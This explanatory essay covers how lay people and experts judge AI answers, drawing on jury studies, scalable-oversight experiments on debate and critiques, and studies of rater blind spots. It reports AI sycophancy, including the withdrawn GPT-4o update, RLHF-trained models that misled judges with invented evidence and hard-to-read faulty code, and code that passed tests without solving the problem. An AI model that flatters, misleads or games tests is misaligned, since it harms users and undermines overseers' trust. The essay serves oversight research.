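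Some simple aids help jurors. Hans and colleagues showed mock jurors a one-hour video of a trial in which two experts disagreed about DNA from hairs. Jurors understood the evidence better when they had a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist that guided them through the decision. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference in this study, although they have often helped in other research. Notes are probably more useful in a three-week trial than in a one-hour video.

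Jurors can also do well without understanding everything. Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials about matters such as trade secrets and polluted groundwater, and considered 11 of the verdicts at least moderately defensible, though this is one scholar's opinion. He attributed the worst results largely to other people's mistakes. In one asbestos case, an expert for the people suing said that their lung disease gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, so the jury awarded damages as if every victim would become as ill as the sickest. In the groundwater case, jurors asked the judge about a question on the verdict form that they didn't understand. His answer was confusing too, and the court later overturned the verdict because the jurors' answers were inconsistent.

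### What deliberation adds

The mock jurors in the DNA experiment took a test on the scientific evidence before and after they deliberated. Those with less formal education understood less at first and gained the most from the discussion. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice, but it fits what Diamond and her colleagues observed when an Arizona court let them videotape 50 civil juries. The jurors with the best understanding of the expert evidence explained it to the others and tended to have the most influence.

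The Arizona jurors could also question witnesses, and their questions show that they paid attention to more than the experts' credentials. Of the 257 questions they asked experts, only 5.8% were about qualifications or experience. A third were about what had caused the injury or damage, and others asked about the basis for the expert's conclusions.

Better understanding doesn't necessarily change the verdict. Kalven and Zeisel estimated that the side with a majority on the first vote won about nine times out of ten. Unlike a simple vote, discussion lets a juror explain something that everyone else has missed, but she still has to persuade people who have already made up their minds. Discussion can also spread a mistake. If the only juror who knows any chemistry has misunderstood the evidence, the others may adopt her error because she sounds informed.

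A group's make-up and rules affect the quality of its discussion. In two mock-jury experiments by Amanda Bergold and Kovera, members of diverse juries made high-quality contributions more often than members of less diverse ones. Hans also reports that juries of 12 establish facts better than juries of six, and that requiring unanimity makes deliberation more rigorous. If ten votes are enough for a verdict, the majority can stop listening to the two jurors who disagree.

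### What carries over to rating AI

None of these experiments involved AI, but developers could easily copy several features of a trial. A developer who wants a lay panel to judge a chatbot's medical answer can have one pharmacist argue for it and another against it. (Some researchers have AI systems argue the two sides before a lay judge.) The asbestos case shows the danger of hearing only one side. But the panel might respond to any dispute by distrusting both pharmacists, so the developer should include some answers known to be good and check that the panel still approves them. The pharmacist arguing against an answer should also point to a specific fault, such as a missing warning about bleeding, rather than say that chatbots often make mistakes.

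A panel's instructions need to state how much risk is acceptable. Otherwise, two panels may agree that an answer carries a 5% risk of serious harm, yet one may pass it and the other reject it. The developer can ask for the estimated risk and the verdict separately, to see whether the panels disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept. It can then set the limit itself or ask a representative panel to do so. A glossary and a short checklist would probably also help, and a trial run would catch questions like the one that confused the groundwater jury.

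Discussion is most useful when some raters know or notice things that others don't. Raters should still record private verdicts before the discussion, and the developer can't treat votes cast after it as independent. Sixty raters in 12 panels of five provide 12 joint verdicts, and if every panel heard from the same two pharmacists, even those 12 may share a mistake.

The time juries spend on each case is much harder to copy. Twelve jurors who give ten hours to a trial spend 120 hours on one verdict. Allen and colleagues' fact-checking workers took 36 seconds per article, a rate that would produce 12,000 ratings in the same 120 hours. A developer might spend that much time on a rule that its chatbot will apply in millions of conversations, but it can't do so for every preference comparison. Evidence that juries cope with complicated cases is therefore weak evidence about raters who spend less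 than a minute on each answer.

Jurors also have a duty to decide, and their decision has serious consequences for someone in the room, but it is less clear how much this matters. MacCoun notes that when experiments compared mock jurors with people who believed they were deciding a real case, the mock jurors were more lenient in some experiments, less lenient in others, and no different in the rest. Paying people for accuracy hasn't consistently improved their decisions on absorbing tasks either. A panel discussing one difficult case may therefore take it seriously even without such serious consequences.

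Someone rating their 200th pair of chatbot answers in an afternoon may be less motivated to think hard than a juror. MacCoun describes research showing that people with little motivation to think hard rely more on superficial cues, such as the number of arguments rather than their quality. A bored rater may well prefer an answer with five weak reasons to one with two good ones.

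## Helping lay raters judge answers beyond their own knowledge

Raters increasingly lack the knowledge to tell whether an answer is right, however hard they think. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 lay people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. The participants could search the web, and on average they judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker.

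Hiring domain experts only postpones the problem, because an AI system may come to know more than they do. There are also too few experts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that developers can expand AI output by adding computers, while checking depends on people's time, so the share of output that anyone can verify will shrink. Researchers are therefore testing whether AI systems can help people judge answers they couldn't have produced themselves. This field is called scalable oversight, and its main difficulty is that the AI helper may also be wrong.

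### Putting a model between non-experts and experts

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test design known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model's knowledge falls between that of two groups of people. For medical advice, the less knowledgeable group might be office workers and the more knowledgeable group doctors. The office workers try to get reliable advice from the model without consulting a doctor or a medical book. When they think they have succeeded, the doctors check the results.

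The design needs both office workers and doctors. The office workers are in the position that everyone will be in once models know more than any expert. A test with doctors alone would show only how well doctors can supervise a model that knows less than they do. But doctors are needed to judge whether the advice that office workers find convincing is right. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. People without the expertise to check the work try to get a model to write a specification for a product they have in mind, and experts evaluate the specification.

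Bowman, Hyun and colleagues were the first to try Cotra's idea, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions alone and with a chatbot. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
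|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The experiment was small and simpler than Cotra's design. Each column covers four people, because the researchers left out one participant per task who did too well alone to count as a non-expert. The experiment used an answer key in place of experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could show them if the model knew more than anyone else.

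The people using the model may not have checked its answers much. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. The paper suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

We can roughly estimate the score that working this way would produce. Each question had four options, so someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the others would score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If she asked the model instead of guessing, and it was right 57.2% of the time, she would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 76%, almost exactly what people using the model achieved. This doesn't prove that they worked this way, since people aren't always sure what they know and the model may be weaker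 on the questions they find hard. But if they did, the benefit will disappear once models know everything the raters know.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, asking 192 people questions that few of them could answer, about law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. Each question had two options, and the model's answers were right 75% of the time. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, so they would have done better by copying it. In a second experiment, 106 people spent about 20 minutes per question researching the model's answer online. Half of them also received an AI-written list of points to look into, but it didn't help. People with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

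### How a debate works

If asking a model questions isn't enough, a second model can look for mistakes in what the first one says. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 under the name of debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, produced the best-known early result with human judges. Their procedure was as follows:

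1. The researchers choose a question about a science-fiction story, with one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The judge sees the question and both answers but never the story.
2. Two copies of the same model read the story, and the researchers assign each copy one of the answers to defend.
3. Both copies write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. They can quote the story, and software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly.
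4. Each copy reads the other's argument and responds. There are three rounds in all.
5. The judge reads the transcript, picks an answer and states her confidence.

Judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. On the roughly two-thirds of questions where they were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time. These judges were better than a typical rater pool would supply, because the researchers had trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best.

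The verified quotations were crucial because, as Khan and colleagues point out, without them the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. When judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Most people who use a chatbot hear from only one system. Researchers imitate this with consultancy, in which one AI system defends an assigned answer and a judge can question the system. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were right 78% of the time with a single adviser, well below their score with debate. When the researchers made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate with debate but less accurate with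 a single adviser.

Newer experiments have tested debate on real-world claims, where judges bring their own beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology, with 507 people in total. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

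| | Before or without help | With a single adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, adviser | 61% | 60% | |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63% | | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, adviser | 51% | 49% | |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41% | | 58% |

Debate helped in all three experiments, but much less reliably than the first row suggests. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judges who saw a debate started at 41%, below chance, so tossing a coin would have raised their score to about 50%. They finished about 9 points above judges with a single adviser, a gap that luck could produce with roughly 100 people in each group. Carro and colleagues also note that earlier tests of short debates found no benefit.

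Taking the majority verdict of several judges after a debate raised accuracy to 62.5%, and giving more confident judges more weight raised it to 65.3%. Letting small groups discuss the debate for a few minutes added nothing, perhaps because everyone had read the same transcript and few had anything new to contribute. AI models weren't a dependable substitute for human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

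In Rahman and colleagues' data, single advisers did more harm than good. In 83 sessions, a correct adviser argued against a judge who had started with the wrong answer, and about 62 of these judges changed to the right one. In 140 sessions, an adviser defending a false answer argued against a judge who had started with the right one, and about 71 of these judges changed to the wrong one. Judges resisted false advice more often than correct advice, but more were misled than corrected because more had started out right.

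Real chatbots aren't wrong half the time, so these experiments exaggerate the risk of taking a chatbot's advice, but not the problem for a developer who wants raters to catch errors. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and argues so well that raters approve 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. The raters' verdicts will be correct in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases. But they reject only 10% of the wrong answers and the same share of the right ones, so their ratings contain no information about which answers are wrong.

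Inexperienced people can benefit from following good advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether tutors had praised pupils correctly. People who weren't tutors mostly followed the AI system's advice and became more accurate, while experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions. But the AI system alone was more accurate than either group using its advice, so in this case people didn't provide useful oversight.

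### When style decides the debate

The most negative recent result comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). AI systems debated which of two suspects was guilty in each of four detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. Some versions changed one side's style of argument but kept the facts of the case the same. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

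The researchers used only altered debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But a system trained to win debates could discover such tactics. The experiment shows that style can distort a debate, but because it included no unaided judges, it doesn't show whether judges would have done better without a debate.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the order was the same in every version of a given story, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by showing each debate to half the judges in one order and half in the other.

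Among the participants who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those who focused on physical evidence may have been better judges to begin with, but it would be easy to test whether asking everyone to look for it helps.

### Critiques that a lay rater can check

A written critique can direct a rater's attention to evidence without a full debate. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient on warfarin that he can take ibuprofen, and a critic model reviews the reply. The patient can't check a critique that only calls the reply irresponsible, but if it quotes the line in his warfarin leaflet that warns against ibuprofen, he can check that in a minute, even if he distrusts the critic.

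Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments support giving raters evidence instead of verdicts. An AI fact-checker judged the sentences it was confident about, and people judged the other 280 of the 1,918. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When raters could see the search results and quotations the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing raters the AI's conclusions and confidence made them rely on it too much.

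The evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice, and some kinds of help that included the AI system's opinion made them less accurate. Developers therefore need to retest a tool on experienced raters. Jain and colleagues also report that in an earlier project, CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in AI answers, beat individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

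AI critics also miss things. AAAI, a large AI conference, tried out AI-written critiques of the papers submitted for its 2026 meeting. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), reviewers said the critiques raised points a person would struggle to notice but overlooked others a person would probably have caught. A rater who checks only the flaws a critic points out will miss the ones it overlooked.

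If all the raters receive the same critique, they may make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a paper from the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people can't establish a pattern, but their close agreement is what one would expect if the critique determined which issues they considered. Asking the AI system to check its own critique is unlikely to help, because it rated the critique highly and found nothing wrong with it.

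### Testing the argument on a proof and a forecast

The case for debate rests on three premises:

1. Judging an answer is easier than producing it.
2. True claims are easier to defend than false ones.
3. The judge can follow the step that decides the dispute.

If all three premises are true, the honest side should usually win, and lay ratings could remain reliable even when the debaters know far more than the judge. How plausible they are depends on the kind of question.

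A long mathematical proof is now a realistic example, since OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026. Checking such a proof is clearly easier than producing it. A mathematician who spends three minutes on each of 10,000 steps will finish in 500 hours, while people may have failed for decades to find the proof. But checking it is still far beyond a lay rater. If the proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step, but a mathematician is still needed to confirm that the theorem it proves is the one people asked about.

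In a debate about a proof, the honest debater has an advantage. Every objection to a valid proof has an answer, and an invalid proof contains at least one step that doesn't follow. A critic who finds that step can point to it, so the judge has to examine only that step instead of the whole proof. But the critic has to find it first. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, which are so long that neither debater can locate the error, even if one of them knows that the conclusion is false. The honest debater can then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which sounds like an excuse.

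A lay judge can follow some decisive steps but not others. If the critic says that step 4,212 divides by zero when *x* is 3, anyone who remembers school algebra can check by substituting the number. If the objection is that a certain space isn't compact, a lay judge would need months of study to check it, and will probably side with whoever sounds more certain. Training could make this worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems with known answers, training through debate made a model less likely to exploit the mistakes of a weaker AI judge. But the critic could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes unless the researchers restricted what the debaters could do.

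Suppose an AI system forecasts a 70% chance that a congestion charge will cut a city's traffic by at least 15% within three years. Judging this forecast is hardly easier than producing it, because the judge has to make her own forecast to decide whether 70% is too high. Waiting three years won't show whether 70% was right either, since even a perfect forecaster who says 70% should expect the event not to happen three times in ten.

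It is also unclear what it would mean for the true side to have an advantage, because neither debater knows what will happen. One can accurately cite a city where traffic fell by 20% after a similar charge, and the other a city where it fell by 4%. Software that verifies quotations would approve both. In Khan and colleagues' debates, models argued better for the correct answer, but that answer was in a text both sides could quote. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which tested AI systems in ordinary conversations, found that true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who weren't confident beforehand. Truth also had a smaller advantage when an AI system was arguing than when a person was.

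A forecast also usually has no single decisive step. It depends on how similar the cities are, what happens to fuel prices, whether the buses improve and how many drivers are exempt, and the judge has to weigh all of these together. She can still catch particular errors. If a debater points out that the 20% fall happened in a year when a bridge was closed for repairs, she can check the dates and give that city less weight. But she still won't know whether the forecast should be 70% or 55%. A developer could use lay judges and debate to check the facts behind such a forecast, but should get the probability itself from forecasters, human or AI, with a good record on similar questions.

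## Recognising AI behaviour that lay raters misjudge

A lay rater usually knows when she can't follow a step in a proof. If she misjudges a chatbot's reply to a man who has quarrelled with his sister, she has no similar sign that she might be wrong, because everyone has had quarrels and has opinions about them. The developer will find such mistakes hard to catch, since she won't hesitate or ask for help.

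### Emotional support that takes the user's side

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister forgot her birthday and that this proves her sister despises her. The chatbot can comfort her by saying that it hurts to be forgotten. It can suggest another explanation, perhaps that her sister has a new baby and is barely sleeping. Or it can agree that her sister despises her, although its only information about the sister is what the woman has just written.

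In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay raters notice three AI behaviours they call soothing, reframing and endorsing. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied to each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. But the "friend" endorsed more and reframed less than the model did without instructions, while the "therapist" did the reverse.

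The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults, who rated how helpful each was and marked which behaviours it contained. Each reply had about three lay raters, and the majority answer counted as the lay verdict. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme separately marked 60 of the same replies. The form divided endorsement into three behaviours: agreeing with the user's explanation of events, agreeing about who was to blame, and raising the emotional intensity. The experts agreed that one of these was present in 30 cases. Lay majorities found 18 of the 30, a sensitivity of 60%, and their specificity was 86%.

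These rates have an odd consequence. Suppose lay majorities make 1,000 such judgments, and endorsement is really present in 30% of them. (In the full set of replies, AI judges found the three behaviours between 19% and 40% of the time.)

| | Endorsement present | Endorsement absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay majority marks it | 180 | 98 | 278 |
| Lay majority doesn't mark it | 120 | 602 | 722 |
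| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The raters would report endorsement in 27.8% of judgments, close to the true 30%, because the 98 false alarms nearly offset the 120 misses. More than a third of their flags would be wrong, but a developer who watched only the overall rate would think the raters were doing well. A reward model trained on their judgments would learn to penalise many harmless replies and pass many that endorse.

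The sensitivity estimate rests on only 30 cases, of which 18 were caught. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 42% to 75%, which would mean between 75 and 174 misses in the table. The two experts also agreed much less on endorsement (kappa 0.40) than on soothing (0.80), so another pair of counsellors might have picked out a different 30 cases. The average lay rating of endorsement agreed with the average expert rating at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other, though averaging makes agreement easier to reach. Two AI judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the same expert average, which is better evidence that lay raters overlooked something.

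Adding lay raters would help only if people miss endorsement for unrelated reasons, because averaging can't remove a bias they all share. The experiment had three raters per reply, so it can't show whether their reasons are unrelated.

The lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the version without instructions 2.73. Chi and colleagues see this as a blind spot, and it may be one. But the roles changed the amount of endorsement only modestly, and raters may have noticed the endorsement and not minded. Sometimes they would be right not to mind, such as when a chatbot agrees that a landlord who illegally kept a tenant's deposit behaved badly. The study didn't follow anyone to see whether endorsement harmed them, but it does show that a helpfulness rating is a poor way to find out which version of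 a chatbot endorses more.

### Empathy according to experts, crowds and the person in trouble

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared lay people and experts on a wider range of questions. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowd workers and several AI models scored 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The scores covered 21 components, such as whether the helper validated the other person's emotions or gave practical advice.

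The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the latter, but its figures for the 21 components have a median of 0.33.) Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. The AI models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

One helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowd workers, one agreed that it dismissed the person's emotions. The other three thought it validated those emotions, encouraged the person to say more, or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions, while experts judge the words. Crowd workers didn't reach the experts' level of agreement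 on one set of conversations even after an hour of training, and averaging several workers' scores didn't close the gap on another.

But for six of the components, Kumar and colleagues also knew how the people with the problems had rated the replies. The crowd's scores agreed with these ratings at a median kappa of 0.33, and the experts' scores at 0.11. At least by this measure, the experts were worse than the crowd at judging whether someone felt understood, validated or cared for.

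Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people in trouble may both have scored generously. This is a fair objection, because kappa depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. Two groups that give mostly sixes and sevens will agree more with each other than with an expert who gives fours, even if all three rank the replies the same way. Comparing the rankings would show whether the crowd could tell which replies had comforted people. Even if it could, a reply that comforts someone can still leave them with a false idea of what happened.

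### Being told that you are right

**Sycophancy** is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It poses a special problem for ratings because the rater is often the person the system has flattered.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is. Across the 11 models they tested, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Their material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

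The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what that person had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their actions. The table shows how many points higher or lower participants' answers were, on a seven-point scale, after affirmation than after criticism.

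| | Imagined conflict, reply's style varied | Imagined conflict, reply's stated source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Flattered participants also said they were more likely to return to the same source for advice. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. In the experiment that varied the stated source, people thought less of a reply if they believed an AI system had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

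The preference for flattery is modest. The margin of error in the real-conflict experiment implies that ratings varied with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the flattering version would beat the critical one in roughly 59 of 100 random comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a gap of ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36, in the reward model's scores. But a chatbot can add agreement to almost any reply, and if doing so raises the score slightly every time, training will gradually make agreement a habit.

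The experiments did not include a neutral reply, partly because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have been rating criticism lower rather than rating praise higher. The effect on training would be the same, but the remedy might differ, since a developer could try to make honest replies kinder. Nobody had established who was to blame in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to leave more convinced that they were right.

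The verdict that the characters in the imagined conflicts were in the wrong also came from lay people. Cheng and colleagues checked their measure of sycophancy against the judgments of online crowd workers and got similar results. Ordinary people seem able to judge a quarrel reasonably well if it isn't their own. So a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot was too kind to someone may need a lay rater with no stake in the matter, not necessarily a therapist. But Chi and colleagues' raters had no stake and still missed a good deal of endorsement. Deciding that a stranger behaved badly is probably easier than noticing that a warm, sensible-sounding reply is based on the assumption that he behaved well.

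### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI met this problem in ChatGPT, a product used by hundreds of millions of people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, but withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

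An invented example shows how this can happen. The main signal scores a flattering reply 1.0 and a frank one 1.5, while the signal from users' thumbs scores the flattering reply 2.0 and the frank one 1.0. Training on the main signal alone favours the frank reply, but if both signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 3.0 to 2.5. Training favours flattery whenever the thumbs count for more than half as much as the main signal, even though the main signal's scores stay the same.

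Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests, which generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of people using the old one. Experienced staff who knew the company's written rules for model behaviour also spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

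OpenAI gave more weight to good test results and happy users than to its testers' vague unease, and released the update. It later described the model as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The company called the release "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' reactions look good.

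This account doesn't quite show that the experts were right and the users wrong. The testers hadn't identified the problem, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have felt the same unease about updates that turned out to be fine. A company that held back every model that felt slightly off might release very few. The public also noticed the sycophancy within a weekend. Many of the people who posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business plans had no more expertise than the users in the trial.

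A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply, perhaps a few seconds after reading it. Someone who has had every idea praised for two days can more easily notice that the praise means nothing. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), similarly said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The trial might have gone differently if OpenAI had asked the same users after a week whether they still trusted the model's assessments of their work.

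### Wrong medical answers that look right

Medical questions usually have correct answers, so it is easier to tell how often lay people misjudge AI answers to them. In the telemedicine experiment by Shekar and colleagues, the public rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers, compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones. People were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice (3.85 on a five-point scale) as the high-accuracy advice (4.00).

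Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got a much better result in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Five of the replies gave wrong advice. Participants disagreed that the advice was accurate in 58% of judgments of the wrong replies and 14% of judgments of the right ones. Whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative made little difference.

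Individually, these people would be poor safety checkers. Between 11% and 36% of them accepted each wrong reply as accurate, and they most often accepted the one about the headache, which can be an emergency. But the group's most common verdict was correct for all five wrong replies and all ten right ones.

The crowd's task may have been easy, because an AI system had written the wrong replies on request, and deliberate errors are probably easier to spot than errors a system makes when asked for a correct answer. Denecke and Gabarron also judged which replies were accurate without asking a clinician. Still, the contrast with the telemedicine answers makes sense. Most adults know something about heartburn and fevers, but few know whether lung surgery can treat air trapped under the skin, which was one of the telemedicine questions.

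An answer's format also affects how credible people find it. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland the same health claims as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Participants rated the true claims about equally credible in all three formats. They rated the false claims, that urine therapy works and that most people with high blood pressure don't need medicine, 2.17 out of 5 for credibility as an article, 2.56 as a chatbot conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. They found the true claims more credible than the false ones in every format, but the gap was nearly twice as large for the article as for the chatbot.

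The study tested only two false claims, mostly on students, which is too little to establish how much the form matters in general. The forum post also came from a username that hinted at medical expertise. Still, a developer who tests raters on plain text in a spreadsheet could overestimate how well they will judge the same text in a chat window.

People can care about accuracy and still fail to reject wrong answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants read correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They rated the accuracy of both almost equally, averaging 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones. After they were told which answers were right, their trust rose by 0.45 points for correct answers and fell by 1.42 points for incorrect ones. A person's rating of an answer can therefore differ greatly before and after they check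 it.

Experts can also be misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an AI system's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right alone and the AI system was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time if the wrong advice had no supporting citation and only 35% of the time if it had one. The physicians judged whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have approved it because they already believed the advice. Even so, a developer who hires physicians as raters would do well to have them write down their own answer before they see the chatbot's.

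Sometimes people understand what a chatbot is recommending but want something else. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes interviews in urban India about two invented chatbots. One, Verity, recommended rest where many people expected medicine. One participant said of antibiotics, "Even if viral, we can take antibiotics, it will help." Participants with more education tended to prefer Verity, while those with less tended to prefer the other chatbot, Max. Overall, 54% preferred Max, but this near-even split combines two groups that disagreed strongly.

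That is a mistake, because antibiotics don't work on viruses, and it would be bad advice however many people voted for it. But other participants said that parents need to give a sick child something to feel better quickly, which is useful information about what parents will do. If a chatbot recommends only rest, parents may go to a shop that sells antibiotics without a prescription, so it might do better to also recommend something safe for the fever.

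### Training that made errors harder to spot

Nobody designed the answers behind these mistakes to get past the rater. Training can produce answers that mislead raters without anyone intending it, as Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to answer questions about long passages and write computer programs, using rewards that stood in for human approval. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

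The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. On the reading questions, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Some of their faulty programs passed the simple tests people tried and were harder to read than before, so the faults were easy to miss.

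Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only for correctness, measured by an answer key or a full set of program tests. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, this training didn't reward good explanations, and people often said they were unsure. Relying on approval can therefore undervalue a system that has become more accurate.

These models are now old, and automatic checks have since taken over much of the rating of mathematics and code. Those checks can also miss faults. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the general problem. Automatic checks can't be used to decide personal questions, such as whether a man should apologise to his sister. For those, developers still depend on people's ratings or on AI judges that may share people's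 weaknesses. The GPT-4o update came out seven months after Wen and colleagues published their warning.

### Fiction and differences of taste

Lay people and experts also disagree about stories, where it is much harder to say that the lay people are wrong. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked trained writers and AI models to write short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. Some readers had trained in master of fine arts (MFA) writing programmes, and the others were college-educated members of the public.

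The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no preference, higher numbers favour the AI passage and lower numbers favour the human one.

| | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
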